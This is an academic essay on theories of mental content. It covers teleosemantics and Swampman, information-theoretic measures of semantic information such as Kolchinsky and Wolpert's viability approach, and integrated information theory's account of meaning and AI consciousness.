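Dretske's theory is the hardest to apply, since the frogs in this example don't learn to snap. If natural selection can recruit the state instead of learning, the problem of the bacteria returns. Even then, the state's content wouldn't explain the snap, because the state is innate. None of the four theories gives a reason to prefer "fly" as the content, since a small beetle would also feed the frog.

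One objection to Millikan's choice is that it makes contents too detailed. Snapping at a fly doesn't help if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food, and no crow". Millikan can exclude constant conditions such as gravity, because content includes only what varies with the state, but infections and crows do vary. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer snorf this way", although the kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski points out that they would happily join a crowd of snorf around a red flag. Millikan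 accepts the result, arguing that what causes a state can't be all that it represents, because a tortoise can't see that something is nutritious either.

Neander can cite vision scientists in support, since they usually assume that a visual system represents visible features first and hidden ones later, if at all. Nicholas Agar proposed "small, dark, moving food" as a compromise. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

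The two sides agree about what any experiment would find. If someone replaces the flies with pellets, the frog keeps snapping and goes hungry. "Small, dark and moving" predicts the snapping, and "food" explains why frogs have the habit. Someone who asks what the state does for the frog has more reason to choose "food". But that choice depends on a decision about what content should explain, which interventions on the frog's brain can't settle.

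### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into his molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on with his philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of selection or learning, then nothing in his head represents anything, so he isn't mistaken when he takes blowing paper for a cat.

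Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* echoes Shylock in asking whether Swampman doesn't laugh when someone tickles him, and its named targets include Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander. Ludwig's objection to Dretske raises the same difficulty with a person who came into existence five minutes ago.

One can accept the result and distrust the intuition. Teleosemantic theories usually aim to discover what content is, as chemists discovered what water is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, people can recognise water without being experts on its nature, and the same may be true of thoughts. Some ordinary properties also depend on the past in ways that don't show. Skin can be just as red and sore as sunburnt skin, but it isn't sunburnt unless the sun caused it. Rupert adds that a theory meant for cognitive science has to be judged by how well it explains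 data, and can depart from everyday ideas if it succeeds.

This reply is weaker than it looks. A neuroscientist who recorded from Swampman's brain would find cells that respond to faces, and could use their activity to predict whom he would greet. It would be odd if the same results explained how Davidson recognises a friend but not how Swampman does.

Shea's theory requires much less history than Millikan's. Swampman has no task functions when he first appears, so his states have no content. He begins to acquire task functions and content once his actions start keeping him alive or feedback starts to shape them. Shea's theory therefore still has the strange result that Swampman's states lack content, but only for a short time. On Millikan's theory, he would have to wait much longer for any functions that depend on natural selection.

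Other philosophers define function without appealing to history. On Robert Cummins's account, a part's function is what it contributes now to some complex activity of the whole, so Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from the first beat. But if a function is something a part can do now, a heart that can no longer pump has no function to fail at. Some defenders reply that a malfunction is a departure from what is statistically normal for parts of that kind. That works for Davidson's heart, but it is unclear which kind Swampman's heart belongs to, unless looking like a human heart is enough to make it one.

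A system's history adds nothing to the causal influence its states have now, but it provides a standard by which their effects can count as wrong. Suppose lightning also produced a copy of the robot with two registers. Intervening on the registers would have the same effects in both machines. But if both had crossed leads, only the original would have a fault, because someone built it to reach the food. The copy would just be a machine that usually goes the other way. History also gives reasons to choose one content over another, though not enough to settle the case of the frog.

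A standard of correctness may also come from what a system needs to survive, not only from its past. A frog that lightning assembled this morning has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory it makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, even though it will starve if it catches nothing else.

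## Measuring the information an agent needs to survive

A frog will live longer if its brain carries information about where the flies are, even if lightning assembled the frog this morning and it has no evolutionary history. Two formal measures are intended to build on this by using an agent's own success to determine which information counts, so that no observer has to specify the agent's task. The first measures correlations between a successful agent's internal states and its surroundings. The second measures whether the agent survives when those correlations are broken.

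### Information that goes beyond the sensors

A digital camera's memory matches the scene in front of it almost perfectly, but the camera only stores what came in through the lens. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, therefore count only the information that internal states carry over and above what the sensors carry. Their measure is

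R = I(E; M | S)

where E is the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S the state of its sensors. The bar means "given", so R is how much M reduces uncertainty about E for someone who already has the sensor readings. In the robot with two registers, R is 0 for both registers while the sensor is still reporting, because each register only repeats it. If the sensor goes blank before the robot moves, the registers hold the only trace of where the food is, and R rises to 0.53 bits.

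Marstaller and colleagues tested whether R is related to success by evolving simulated agents to play a game. The agent moves left or right along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. It should catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors point straight up, with a gap two squares wide in the middle, so most readings don't reveal the size of the block. To play well, the agent has to combine readings from at least two moments.

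Each controller had four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. Some controllers were artificial neural networks, which add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a smooth function. Others were "Markov brains", in which small logic gates read some nodes and switch others on or off. Evolution could rewire both kinds. Each kind had 200 runs of 10,000 generations, with 100 controllers per generation. A controller's fitness was the share of the 80 possible starting conditions that it handled correctly.

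Markov brains evolved perfect play in 18 of the 200 runs. No neural network did, though the best got 77 of the 80 cases right. R rose over the generations in both kinds, but more in the Markov brains. At the end of the runs, fitter Markov brains tended to have a higher R, with a correlation of 0.55. For the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the neural networks had more trouble storing information about the world. They also suggest that R should predict long-term success in any cognitive system, but their neural network results don't support this.

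This measurement also depends on the observer's choices. The game has 1,600 possible situations, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no features, such as whether the block is large and whether it is moving left. They acknowledge that these features reflect their own view of what matters. They also decided that catching a large block was a failure. The only consequence for the agent is that its controller is less likely to be copied into the next generation.

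R also doesn't measure whether the agent uses the information. Marstaller and colleagues calculate it from how often states occur together while the agent plays, so once the robot's sensor has gone blank, the idle register B scores as high as register A. They could distinguish the two by forcing each node to 0 or 1 and seeing whether fitness changes, but they use this test to find inert nodes, not to calculate R. Evolution makes it likely that some of the information in a fit agent's memory is there because it helps, but a useless copy doesn't lower these agents' fitness.

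### Scrambling the link with the environment

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, put the intervention into the definition. For them, semantic information is the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. Unlike theories based on selection, this applies to the lightning frog, and even to rocks and hurricanes. The procedure is:

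1. Divide the world into a system X and its environment Y. Choose a timescale τ and a starting distribution p(x₀, y₀), which gives the probability of each combination of system state and environment at the start.
2. Define the system's viability at time τ as its negative entropy, V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) · log₂ p(x_τ). The entropy H is the uncertainty, in bits, about which state the system will be in.
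3. Scramble the start by replacing p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀) · p(y₀). Each system state and each environment is as common as before, but they no longer go together.
4. Let the original and the scrambled version run until τ, and compare.

The value of the information is the viability that scrambling destroys:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Entropy may seem an odd measure of staying alive. The reason for it is that living things occupy a tiny corner of the states their matter could be in. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones. If a system has N possible states and only n of them are viable, with n much smaller than N, then

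P(viable) ≲ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ n)

As the entropy H approaches its maximum, log₂ N, the chance that an organism is still viable falls towards zero. So the organism has to keep its entropy low to stay alive, whatever its viable states are.

Some birds hide food and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of them would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how many crumble. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also makes little difference to its survival over an hour. The value of information is therefore high for the birds and close to zero for rocks and hurricanes.

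ΔV doesn't show *which* information matters. Suppose an animal has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and another 1,000 bits about things that don't affect it. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble partially, using a function φ that sorts states of the environment into groups. After this intervention, the system's state depends only on the group. They look for the grouping that preserves the least information without changing the system's viability, and call what is left the amount of semantic information:

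I_sem = min over φ of I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), provided that V(scrambled by φ) = V(actual)

For the animal, this is 1 bit. The idea resembles Chalmers's rule for the light switch, which merged lever positions with the same effect, but here φ merges states of the environment that have the same effect on survival.

### Food in five places

Kolchinsky and Wolpert test this on a small simulated agent. Food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle, at place 3, with an internal "target" that matches the food's location. It moves towards the target one place at a time, and eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. If it hasn't eaten after five steps, it dies. They assign death an entropy of 100 bits because there are many more ways to be dead than alive.

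The agent starts with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But if the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can reach it immediately, so it doesn't matter which of these three targets it has. The best grouping is therefore {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and

I_sem = 0.2 · log₂ 5 + 0.6 · log₂(5/3) + 0.2 · log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

About 60% of the agent's information is semantic.

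Now suppose the target is random. The agent is in danger only if the food is at either end, which has a probability of 0.4. With food at place 1, for example, targets 3, 4 and 5 leave the agent too far away. It therefore starves with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. At 100 bits per death, this lowers viability by about 24 bits, close to the 22.1 bits that Kolchinsky and Wolpert get from the full model. Unlike the 1.37 bits, this figure depends heavily on the 100 bits they assigned to death.

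In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. It again has 2.32 bits of information, 1.37 of them semantic, but the value of the information is now −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer with a random target. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) make the point more generally in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They prove that a controller for a simple control task needs a minimum of information to succeed, and then construct controllers with identical information measures and opposite results.

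Information can apparently have negative value without misrepresenting the world, contrary to what Kolchinsky and Wolpert say. The fleeing agent's target matches the food every time, and the fault is in what the agent does with it, as in the robot with crossed leads. Another quantity Kolchinsky and Wolpert define is a better candidate for measuring misrepresentation. It scores each combination of a system state x and an environment state y separately, as log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ], using the probabilities that remain after the optimal scrambling. Suppose the robot runs out of power unless it finds food. When its registers hold "left" and the food is on the left, the score is log₂(0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.85 bits. When they hold "left" and the food is on the right, it is log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ −2.32 bits. A negative score identifies the occasions on which the state was misleading. This would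 work even for a beaver whose tail slaps are mostly false alarms, as long as danger is more likely when it slaps than when it doesn't.

However, the method can't be used to distinguish register A from register B. The function φ merges states of the environment, so removing the difference between "food on the left" and "food on the right" removes it from both registers at once. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their framework avoids the question of what internal representations a system uses, if any. The method establishes that the robot needs information about the food, but finding out which internal state supplies it still requires intervening on the registers one at a time.

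### Information that arrives along the way

The five-place agent has *stored* semantic information, which is there from the start. A bacterium that swims towards food keeps acquiring new information as it goes, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the part it needs *observed* semantic information. They measure the flow by transfer entropy:

T = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

Transfer entropy measures how much the environment's current state helps predict the system's next state, beyond what the system's own current state already predicts. The intervention leaves the starting conditions unchanged but scrambles the system's response to the environment at every step.

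*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, while food appears at random places and decays. It turns towards food within a distance R and collects any food within a smaller distance r. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime instead of negative entropy.

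Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by making the sensor noisy. Each time the forager detects food, its heading is off by a random angle of up to πη radians to either side, where η runs from 0 to 1. The sensor supplies log₂(1/η) bits per detection. At η = 1 the heading is completely random and the forager gets no information, while at η = 0.5 it gets 1 bit. The researchers simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

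A little noise hardly shortened the foragers' lives, because a forager that sets off slightly in the wrong direction still passes close enough to the food to collect it. It starts to miss food only when the largest possible error exceeds the angle whose sine is r/R. The critical noise level is therefore

η_c = (1/π) · arcsin(r/R)

In the simulations R was four times r, which gives an angle of about 14.5 degrees, an η_c of about 0.08 and a threshold of about 3.6 bits per detection. Below this threshold, foragers with less information died sooner. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same when the foragers searched by random walks instead of in straight lines. An extra bit lengthened life most near the threshold, while a slightly better sensor made little difference to a forager whose sensor was very bad.

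3.6 bits isn't the amount of semantic information under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, which allows no loss of viability. Even slight noise makes the forager travel a bit further, which lowers its viability. Only a perfect sensor would prevent any loss, and in this model a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits. Researchers therefore have to decide how small a loss to ignore. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), a study of a simulated bacterium, makes this choice explicit by measuring how much information the bacterium needs to reach a set percentage of its maximum viability. The bacterium needed three receptors' worth of information in the harshest environment and four in two milder ones.

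*Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which models a planet and its biosphere, reports a plateau of this kind without an intervention. Its thresholds are at about half and three quarters of the maximum mutual information. The paper does not call them semantic thresholds because it lacks a full set of counterfactual runs.

### What the observer still chooses

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that if a scientist assigns a goal to a system, the resulting "semantic" information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Yet they admit that in their own framework the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist". *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kolchinsky co-wrote, instead describes viability as an emergent property of how agent and environment interact. Both descriptions are partly right, because someone chooses the viability function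 and the dynamics then determine how viable the system is.

The researcher also chooses the timescale. Scrambling the memories of the food-hiding birds has almost no effect on their survival within a second and a large effect within a year. After a century it has no effect, because all the birds would be dead either way. The result also depends on the boundary between the bird and its environment. If we count the hidden food as part of the bird, its memory of the hiding places is no longer information about the environment. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as something the observer specifies, and propose checking whether results hold across several plausible boundaries.

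The starting distribution can also hide a dependence. Suppose the food in the five-place model is *always* at place 1, and the agent's target is always 1. The food's location is certain, so the mutual information is 0, and the semantic information must be 0 too. But changing the target to 5 would kill the agent. Scrambling can reveal a dependence only on things that vary, so it misses this one. Overwriting the target directly would reveal it.

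Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution "objectively", by finding those that maximise semantic information. They don't say which of their measures to maximise, and different measures can favour different starting distributions. In the five-place model, suppose the agent still starts in the middle with a correct target. The value of its information is highest if the food is always at one end or the other, since scrambling then starves half the agents, but the agent needs only 1 bit. The *amount* of semantic information is highest, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, if places 1, 3 and 5 are equally likely, but scrambling then starves only four agents in nine.

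So the measure still depends on the observer, but it limits what the observer can decide. Someone who picks a task for the five-place agent can decide that the difference between places 2 and 3 matters to it, but someone who picks only a boundary and a timescale can't.

### Whether persisting is the right goal

A rock stays in much the same state for centuries, so it is extremely viable by the entropy standard. This isn't a serious objection, because semantic information depends on how much viability a system loses when its correlations with its environment are scrambled, and a rock loses almost none.

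Low entropy is a more doubtful goal for the frog. Frogs that hop into a freezer end up and stay in very few states, so whatever information led them there would count as raising their viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state. A system could also keep its entropy low while changing its identity, for example from a human to a rhinoceros.

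An alternative is to specify which states count as alive and define viability as the probability of being in one of them. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It gives each agent explicit limits, and an agent that crosses them dies and is removed from the model. Nobody can list the viable states of *E. coli*. The list is easier to write for an artificial system, but whoever writes it is effectively setting the system's goal. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies such a set of viable states to drug delivery. The designer decides what counts as "viable", and the result depends strictly on when viability is checked.

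Organisms also use information for purposes other than survival. A honeybee that detects an intruder at the hive may sting it and die. Information about the intruder then has negative value for the bee, though it may have positive value for the colony. Bartlett and colleagues list survival, growth and replication as goals that living things have of their own. They also discuss a related measure, the fitness value of information, which measures how much faster a population can grow if its members respond to a cue about their environment. In the standard case, the mutual information between cue and environment governs the gain in the maximum growth rate. This measure handles reproduction better, but it applies to populations, because a single frog or robot doesn't have a growth rate.

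### Machines that others maintain

Suppose an engineer recharges and repairs the robot every night, whether or not it has found food. Scrambling the link between its registers and the food then has no effect on how long the robot lasts, so its semantic information about the food is 0, even though register A still controls every move. If the engineer starts scrapping robots that return without food, the same information becomes semantic without any change inside the robot.

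One could accept this, since how much an agent needs to find out depends on how generous its surroundings are. When food is plentiful enough, the forager of Sowinski and colleagues is practically immortal even with a random sensor. But by the same reasoning, a pet cat that is fed every day doesn't need information about mice to survive, and nobody would conclude that its brain has stopped representing them. Under a theory based on selection, the cat's visual system can still have the functions it had in its ancestors, whereas the viability measure depends only on what would happen from now on.

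The engineer, who notices when the battery is low, has much of the information that keeps the maintained robot running. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar case, an artificial pancreas that measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The patient is the system here, and survives because the *environment* has information about the system. They suggest measuring this separately, by scrambling the flow of information from system to environment.

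Other research examines how much a system contributes to its own upkeep. *Cognition spaces* (2026) defines a quantity for how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist. This quantity would be close to zero for the robot whose engineer repairs it whatever it does. In the toy world of *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), where acting uses resources, removing an agent's ability to repair itself left no state from which any policy could keep it safe, so better information wouldn't have helped.

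One could also treat the robot and the engineer as a single system and ask what information that system needs. Register A might then matter again, if the engineer depends on the food the robot brings back. But whether the robot's own information counts would still depend on the engineer's habits, which no one could learn by examining the robot alone.

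## Integrated information theory and causal power over oneself

Integrated information theory (IIT) covers only causes inside the robot, so the engineer's habits are irrelevant to it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed IIT to explain consciousness, but it includes a notion of information stricter than mere use, because it counts only the effects that a system's present state has on the system itself.

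John Searle objected that information in Shannon's sense depends on an observer, while consciousness doesn't. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch replied that they use a different notion of information, which measures "differences that make a difference" to a system from its own perspective. Bateson's phrase implies a receiver, which in IIT is the system itself.

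Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from properties that they think no experience could lack, which they call axioms. From each axiom they infer a "postulate" about the physical basis of experience. They define physical existence as the power to "take and make a difference", that is, to be affected and to have effects. Beyond this, there are five postulates:

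1. Intrinsicality: the system has causal power over itself.
2. Information: its present state picks out one specific cause and one specific effect.
3. Integration: it does so as a whole, and not merely as a collection of separate parts.
4. Exclusion: it consists of a definite set of units.
5. Composition: groups of units inside it also have causes and effects within the system, and these overlap to form a structure.

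### One unit and its next state

Suppose a system consists of a single unit that is on or off. At each step it stays as it is with probability *p* and switches with probability 1 − *p*. Write s for its present state and s̄ for a possible next state. Its intrinsic effect information is

ii(s, s̄) = p(s̄ | s) · log₂ [ p(s̄ | s) / p(s̄) ]

Here p(s̄ | s) is the probability that s̄ follows if an experimenter puts the system in state s. The baseline p(s̄) is the average of this probability over all the states the experimenter could have chosen, weighted equally. The logarithm is the "informativeness", which measures how much the present state raises the probability of s̄ above the baseline. The factor in front of it is the "selectivity", which measures how concentrated the system's power is on s̄. In the theory, only the next state with the highest product counts.

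The baseline for this unit is 0.5. If the unit always keeps its state, its intrinsic information is 1 · log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If it keeps its state with probability 0.9, the figure is 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 bits. The same 0.76 was only the first term in the calculation for the robot's registers, because mutual information averages over all possible outcomes, while intrinsic information counts only the outcome that the present state favours. IIT also measures how strongly the present state points to one particular past state, and uses the smaller of the two figures, which are equal for this unit.

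Selectivity makes intrinsic information fall sharply when noise is added. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) describe four connected units without noise, whose state has 4 bits of intrinsic information about the next state. When they made one unit go into the expected state only 60% of the time, the figure fell to 1.95 bits. By Shannon's measure, noise in one on-off unit can remove at most one bit.

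Register A in the robot controls every move, but its intrinsic information is 0. The formula holds everything outside the system fixed, including the sensor. If the sensor reads "left", A will hold "left" next whatever it holds now, so its present state doesn't raise the probability of any next state above the baseline. If the registers kept their old values until a new reading arrived, both A and the idle register B would have some power over their own next states between readings. The measure therefore doesn't track the difference between A and B that interventions on behaviour revealed.

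### The weakest link

To count as one system, several units must have causal power that they would lose if they were separated. Suppose two units, X and Y, each copy the other's last state, and both are on. They will certainly both be on at the next step. If we cut the connection from X to Y and feed Y random noise instead, the probability that both will be on drops to 0.5. IIT measures the loss with the earlier formula, but replaces the baseline with the probability after the cut:

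φ(cut) = p(s̄ | s) · log₂ [ p(s̄ | s) / p_cut(s̄ | s) ]

This gives 1 · log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Every way of cutting this pair costs at least that much.

Now suppose that Y still copies X, but X takes its state from a sensor outside the pair. Replacing Y's signals to X with noise changes nothing, because Y sends none. The probability stays at 1, so the loss is log₂ 1 = 0. A system's integrated information, φ, is the loss at its "weakest link", which is Marshall and colleagues' term for the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever. X and Y therefore have a φ of 0, and by IIT's standard they aren't one system, even though X completely controls Y.

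The same is true of any feed-forward network, in which signals travel from input to output and never return. Such a network can always be divided into two parts so that no signals pass from the second back to the first. Cutting connections in that direction changes nothing, so φ is 0 however large the network is and however well it behaves. The robot's movement may change its sensor's reading, but this loop runs through the outside world, which the calculation holds fixed.

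Many overlapping groups of units can have a φ above 0. The exclusion postulate selects the group with the highest value, which IIT calls a complex, and rules out every group that overlaps with it. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair has a φ of 0.17 and all three units together have 0.13, so the pair is a complex and the trio is ruled out. Bateson included the blind man's stick in the system or left it out depending on what he wanted to explain, but in IIT the causal connections determine the boundary.

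Albantakis and colleagues use three versions of a tollbooth that opens after eight coins to show that systems that behave identically can differ in φ. Each version has three on-off units, cycles through eight states, and opens the gate at the same moment, so a driver couldn't tell them apart. In two of them, the units form a single complex with a φ of 2. In the third, one unit sends signals to the other two but receives none back, so φ is 0 and the system divides into two smaller ones.

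### Alternatives that the system provides for itself

A perfectly reliable unit has the most intrinsic information a single unit can have under the 2022 formula, but it has none under the account Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) give in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. An experimenter can turn such a unit on or off and see it stay that way. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it has only one possible next state. They argue that a system without alternatives can't make a difference to itself.

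They keep the old quantity, which they rename specification, and add a second one called differentiation, −log₂ p(s̄ | s), which is higher the less certain the next state is. Intrinsic information is now the smaller of the two. For the single unit,

ii = min { p · log₂(2p), −log₂ p }

| Probability that the unit stays as it is | 2022 formula | 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
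| 0.744 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible score now belongs to a unit that keeps its state about three times in four.

Since a system's φ can't exceed its intrinsic information, any fully deterministic system now has a φ of 0. That includes all three tollbooths, so the new formula no longer distinguishes them. In 2022 Albantakis and colleagues cited the possibility that neurons interact in a "nearly deterministic" way as a point in the cortex's favour, whereas Mayner and colleagues now stress that brains operate somewhere between rigid order and randomness.

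Mayner and colleagues present the change as a closer fit to the existing axioms. But if a reliable unit can go from the highest score to the lowest under the same axioms, those axioms constrain the mathematics less than one might hope. The baseline for specification also still comes from an experimenter putting the system into every possible state. If only the system's own alternatives should count, it isn't obvious why states imposed by an experimenter are allowed.

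### Messages and meanings

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, compare the two notions. Shannon information requires only a correlation, and it grows when someone adds a second, unconnected channel. Two unconnected parts have no integrated information as a pair, because separating them changes nothing. An engineer measuring Shannon information can also choose which units to read and in how much detail, whereas IIT requires finding the one set of units, at one level of detail, with the highest φ.

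The composition postulate has no counterpart in Shannon's theory. It requires finding every group of units in a complex that has its own irreducible cause and effect within the complex, and every overlap between these causes and effects. The sum of their φ values is Φ, which depends heavily on the wiring. Albantakis and colleagues calculate a Φ of 7.65 for six units in a ring, each copying the one before, and 6,747 for six units with many specialised cross-connections.

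According to IIT, the resulting structure is identical to an experience, and also to what the experience means. In Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's words, "the feeling is the meaning". In their example, Alice sees that her house is on fire and texts Bob. Shannon's theory deals with how reliably the text arrives, but Bob gets its meaning only if it produces a structure in his brain that resembles the one in Alice's. They also imagine a listener who thinks "tang" whenever the speaker thinks "gnat". If each of the speaker's thoughts reliably produced a different thought in the listener, and no two produced the same one, the code would be perfect but the meanings would still differ.

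Meaning is therefore a structure inside the system, whereas most theories of content treat it as a relation to the world. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi accept that evolution and learning shaped Alice's brain to suit its surroundings, but hold that this history plays no part in what her experience means now. On this view, Swampman's thoughts would have their full meaning from the first moment, and a fire would mean the same in a dream as in waking life if the structures were the same.

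This leaves misrepresentation unexplained. Alice's structure is the same whether or not the house is burning, so a mistake must consist in some further relation to the house. Albantakis and colleagues considered making reference to the world an axiom but decided against it, because one can conceive of an experience that isn't about anything. They describe work on how intrinsic meanings capture features of the environment as ongoing. So IIT specifies whom a state has meaning for, but doesn't yet explain what makes the state true or false.

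It also conflicts with the use criterion in ordinary cases. Circuits in Alice's brainstem monitor her blood pressure and correct it. Their signals carry information, have effects that fit that information, and help keep her alive. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi nevertheless conclude that the signals mean nothing to her, because the circuits lie outside the main complex. They conclude the same about the cerebellum, although researchers can decode a great deal from it and it has four times as many neurons as the cortex. They may well be right that Alice feels nothing when her blood pressure changes, but the signals still matter to her body. A physiologist studying how her body regulates itself needs a sense of "for the system" that includes them.

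Conversely, a state can have meaning in IIT without affecting behaviour. A unit that is off contributes to the structure as long as it could have been on, much as a letter that nobody writes can have effects in Bateson's examples. In one five-unit network, Φ is 10.79 when all the units are working. If one is permanently stuck off, it no longer contributes and Φ falls to 3.31. A working system that is almost completely quiet could therefore have a rich inner structure while doing nothing.

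### Why the program makes no difference

Suppose an ordinary computer simulates X and Y, the two units that copy each other. Changing the simulated X changes the simulated Y, so the program's variables pass the usual tests of implementation. But the memory cells that store them don't act on each other directly. A processor reads one and later writes to the other, as it would for any two numbers. IIT requires a loop in the physical machine, but the loop between X and Y is in the program.

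Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through such cases with simple on-off units. A small computer with a stored program simulated another system and reproduced its function completely, yet the two differed by IIT's standards, regardless of what the simulated system did. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the general reason that a computer would probably break up into many small parts whatever software it ran. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not change this. The material doesn't matter, however, so a silicon brain with the same physical connections as a natural one would count just as the natural one does.

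For the same reason, a description of a burning house in a computer's memory would have no meaning for the computer, even if the computer used it to call the fire brigade.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object that this analysis reintroduces an outside viewpoint, because someone has decided to treat the hardware elements as the units. From the system's own perspective, a unit might be a mixture of several hardware variables, like the rotated coordinates that researchers use to find variables in neural networks. They also question the exclusion postulate. If a system can exist at more than one level of detail at once, a simulation could have the relevant structure at its own level, whether or not the chips have it.

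IIT's defenders can answer the first point in principle, because the theory requires a search through all levels of detail for the highest φ, and this search can favour the coarser level. Mayner and colleagues describe a noisy pair of units that has a higher φ when treated as a single larger unit, if a parameter governing the noise is above 0.096. In practice, Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that the full calculation is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. The claim about real computers is therefore an extrapolation from very small ones. This is reasonable if computers at every level resemble the small examples, but nobody has carried out the search.

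### A copy that behaves identically

A feed-forward system can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any recurrent system that works in discrete steps. One way to build the copy is to give each time step its own layer of units and send signals on to the next layer instead of back to the same units. The copy then gives the same outputs for as many steps as it has layers. Albantakis and colleagues accept this and conclude that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does.

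In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues based an objection to IIT, the unfolding argument, on the same fact. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do. A person and a feed-forward copy would give identical reports in every experiment, so no such experiment could show that one was conscious and the other wasn't. Researchers can't use brain activity to decide either, because they disagree about which activity matters. So even if IIT's claim about the copy is right, no evidence of this kind could support it.

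Proponents of IIT reply that the theory should first be tested on humans, who know that they are conscious, and then extended to other systems, as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue in the case of computers. Rough approximations of Φ distinguish people who are awake or dreaming from people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. But the brains of these two groups also differ in their activity and in what they can do, so other theories can explain the same results. Separating IIT from its rivals would require comparing a system with a copy that behaves the same way but is wired differently, and reports can't help there because both would give the same ones.

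Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, raises a similar worry about a *Nature* article that Tononi wrote with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. The article, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi 2026), separates consciousness from intelligence. Fleming, who studies consciousness experimentally, objects that it defines intelligence so broadly that it covers every capacity a psychologist could measure. Anything an AI system did would then count only as more intelligence, so argument would settle whether AI is conscious before anyone ran an experiment.

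The unfolding argument weakens IIT's account of consciousness more than its account of causes. An experimenter who can open both a recurrent system and its unfolded copy will find that cutting a return path changes what the recurrent system does, and that the copy has no such path. Kanai and Ma rely on this difference. An earlier version of their theory merged all states that lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, which made a recurrent system equivalent to its unfolded copy, and even to a giant lookup table. They now include interventions and measurements inside the system, which can distinguish these machines without using φ. Such experiments can't show that information exists *for* a system only if its signals return, a claim that IIT bases on its axioms.

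### What the axioms support

Albantakis and colleagues defend the axioms by asking readers to try to imagine an exception. They argue that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience without unity ends up conceiving of two experiences, each of them unified. Even if this is right, each postulate must still be inferred from its axiom, and they describe that step as an "inference to a good explanation" rather than a proof.

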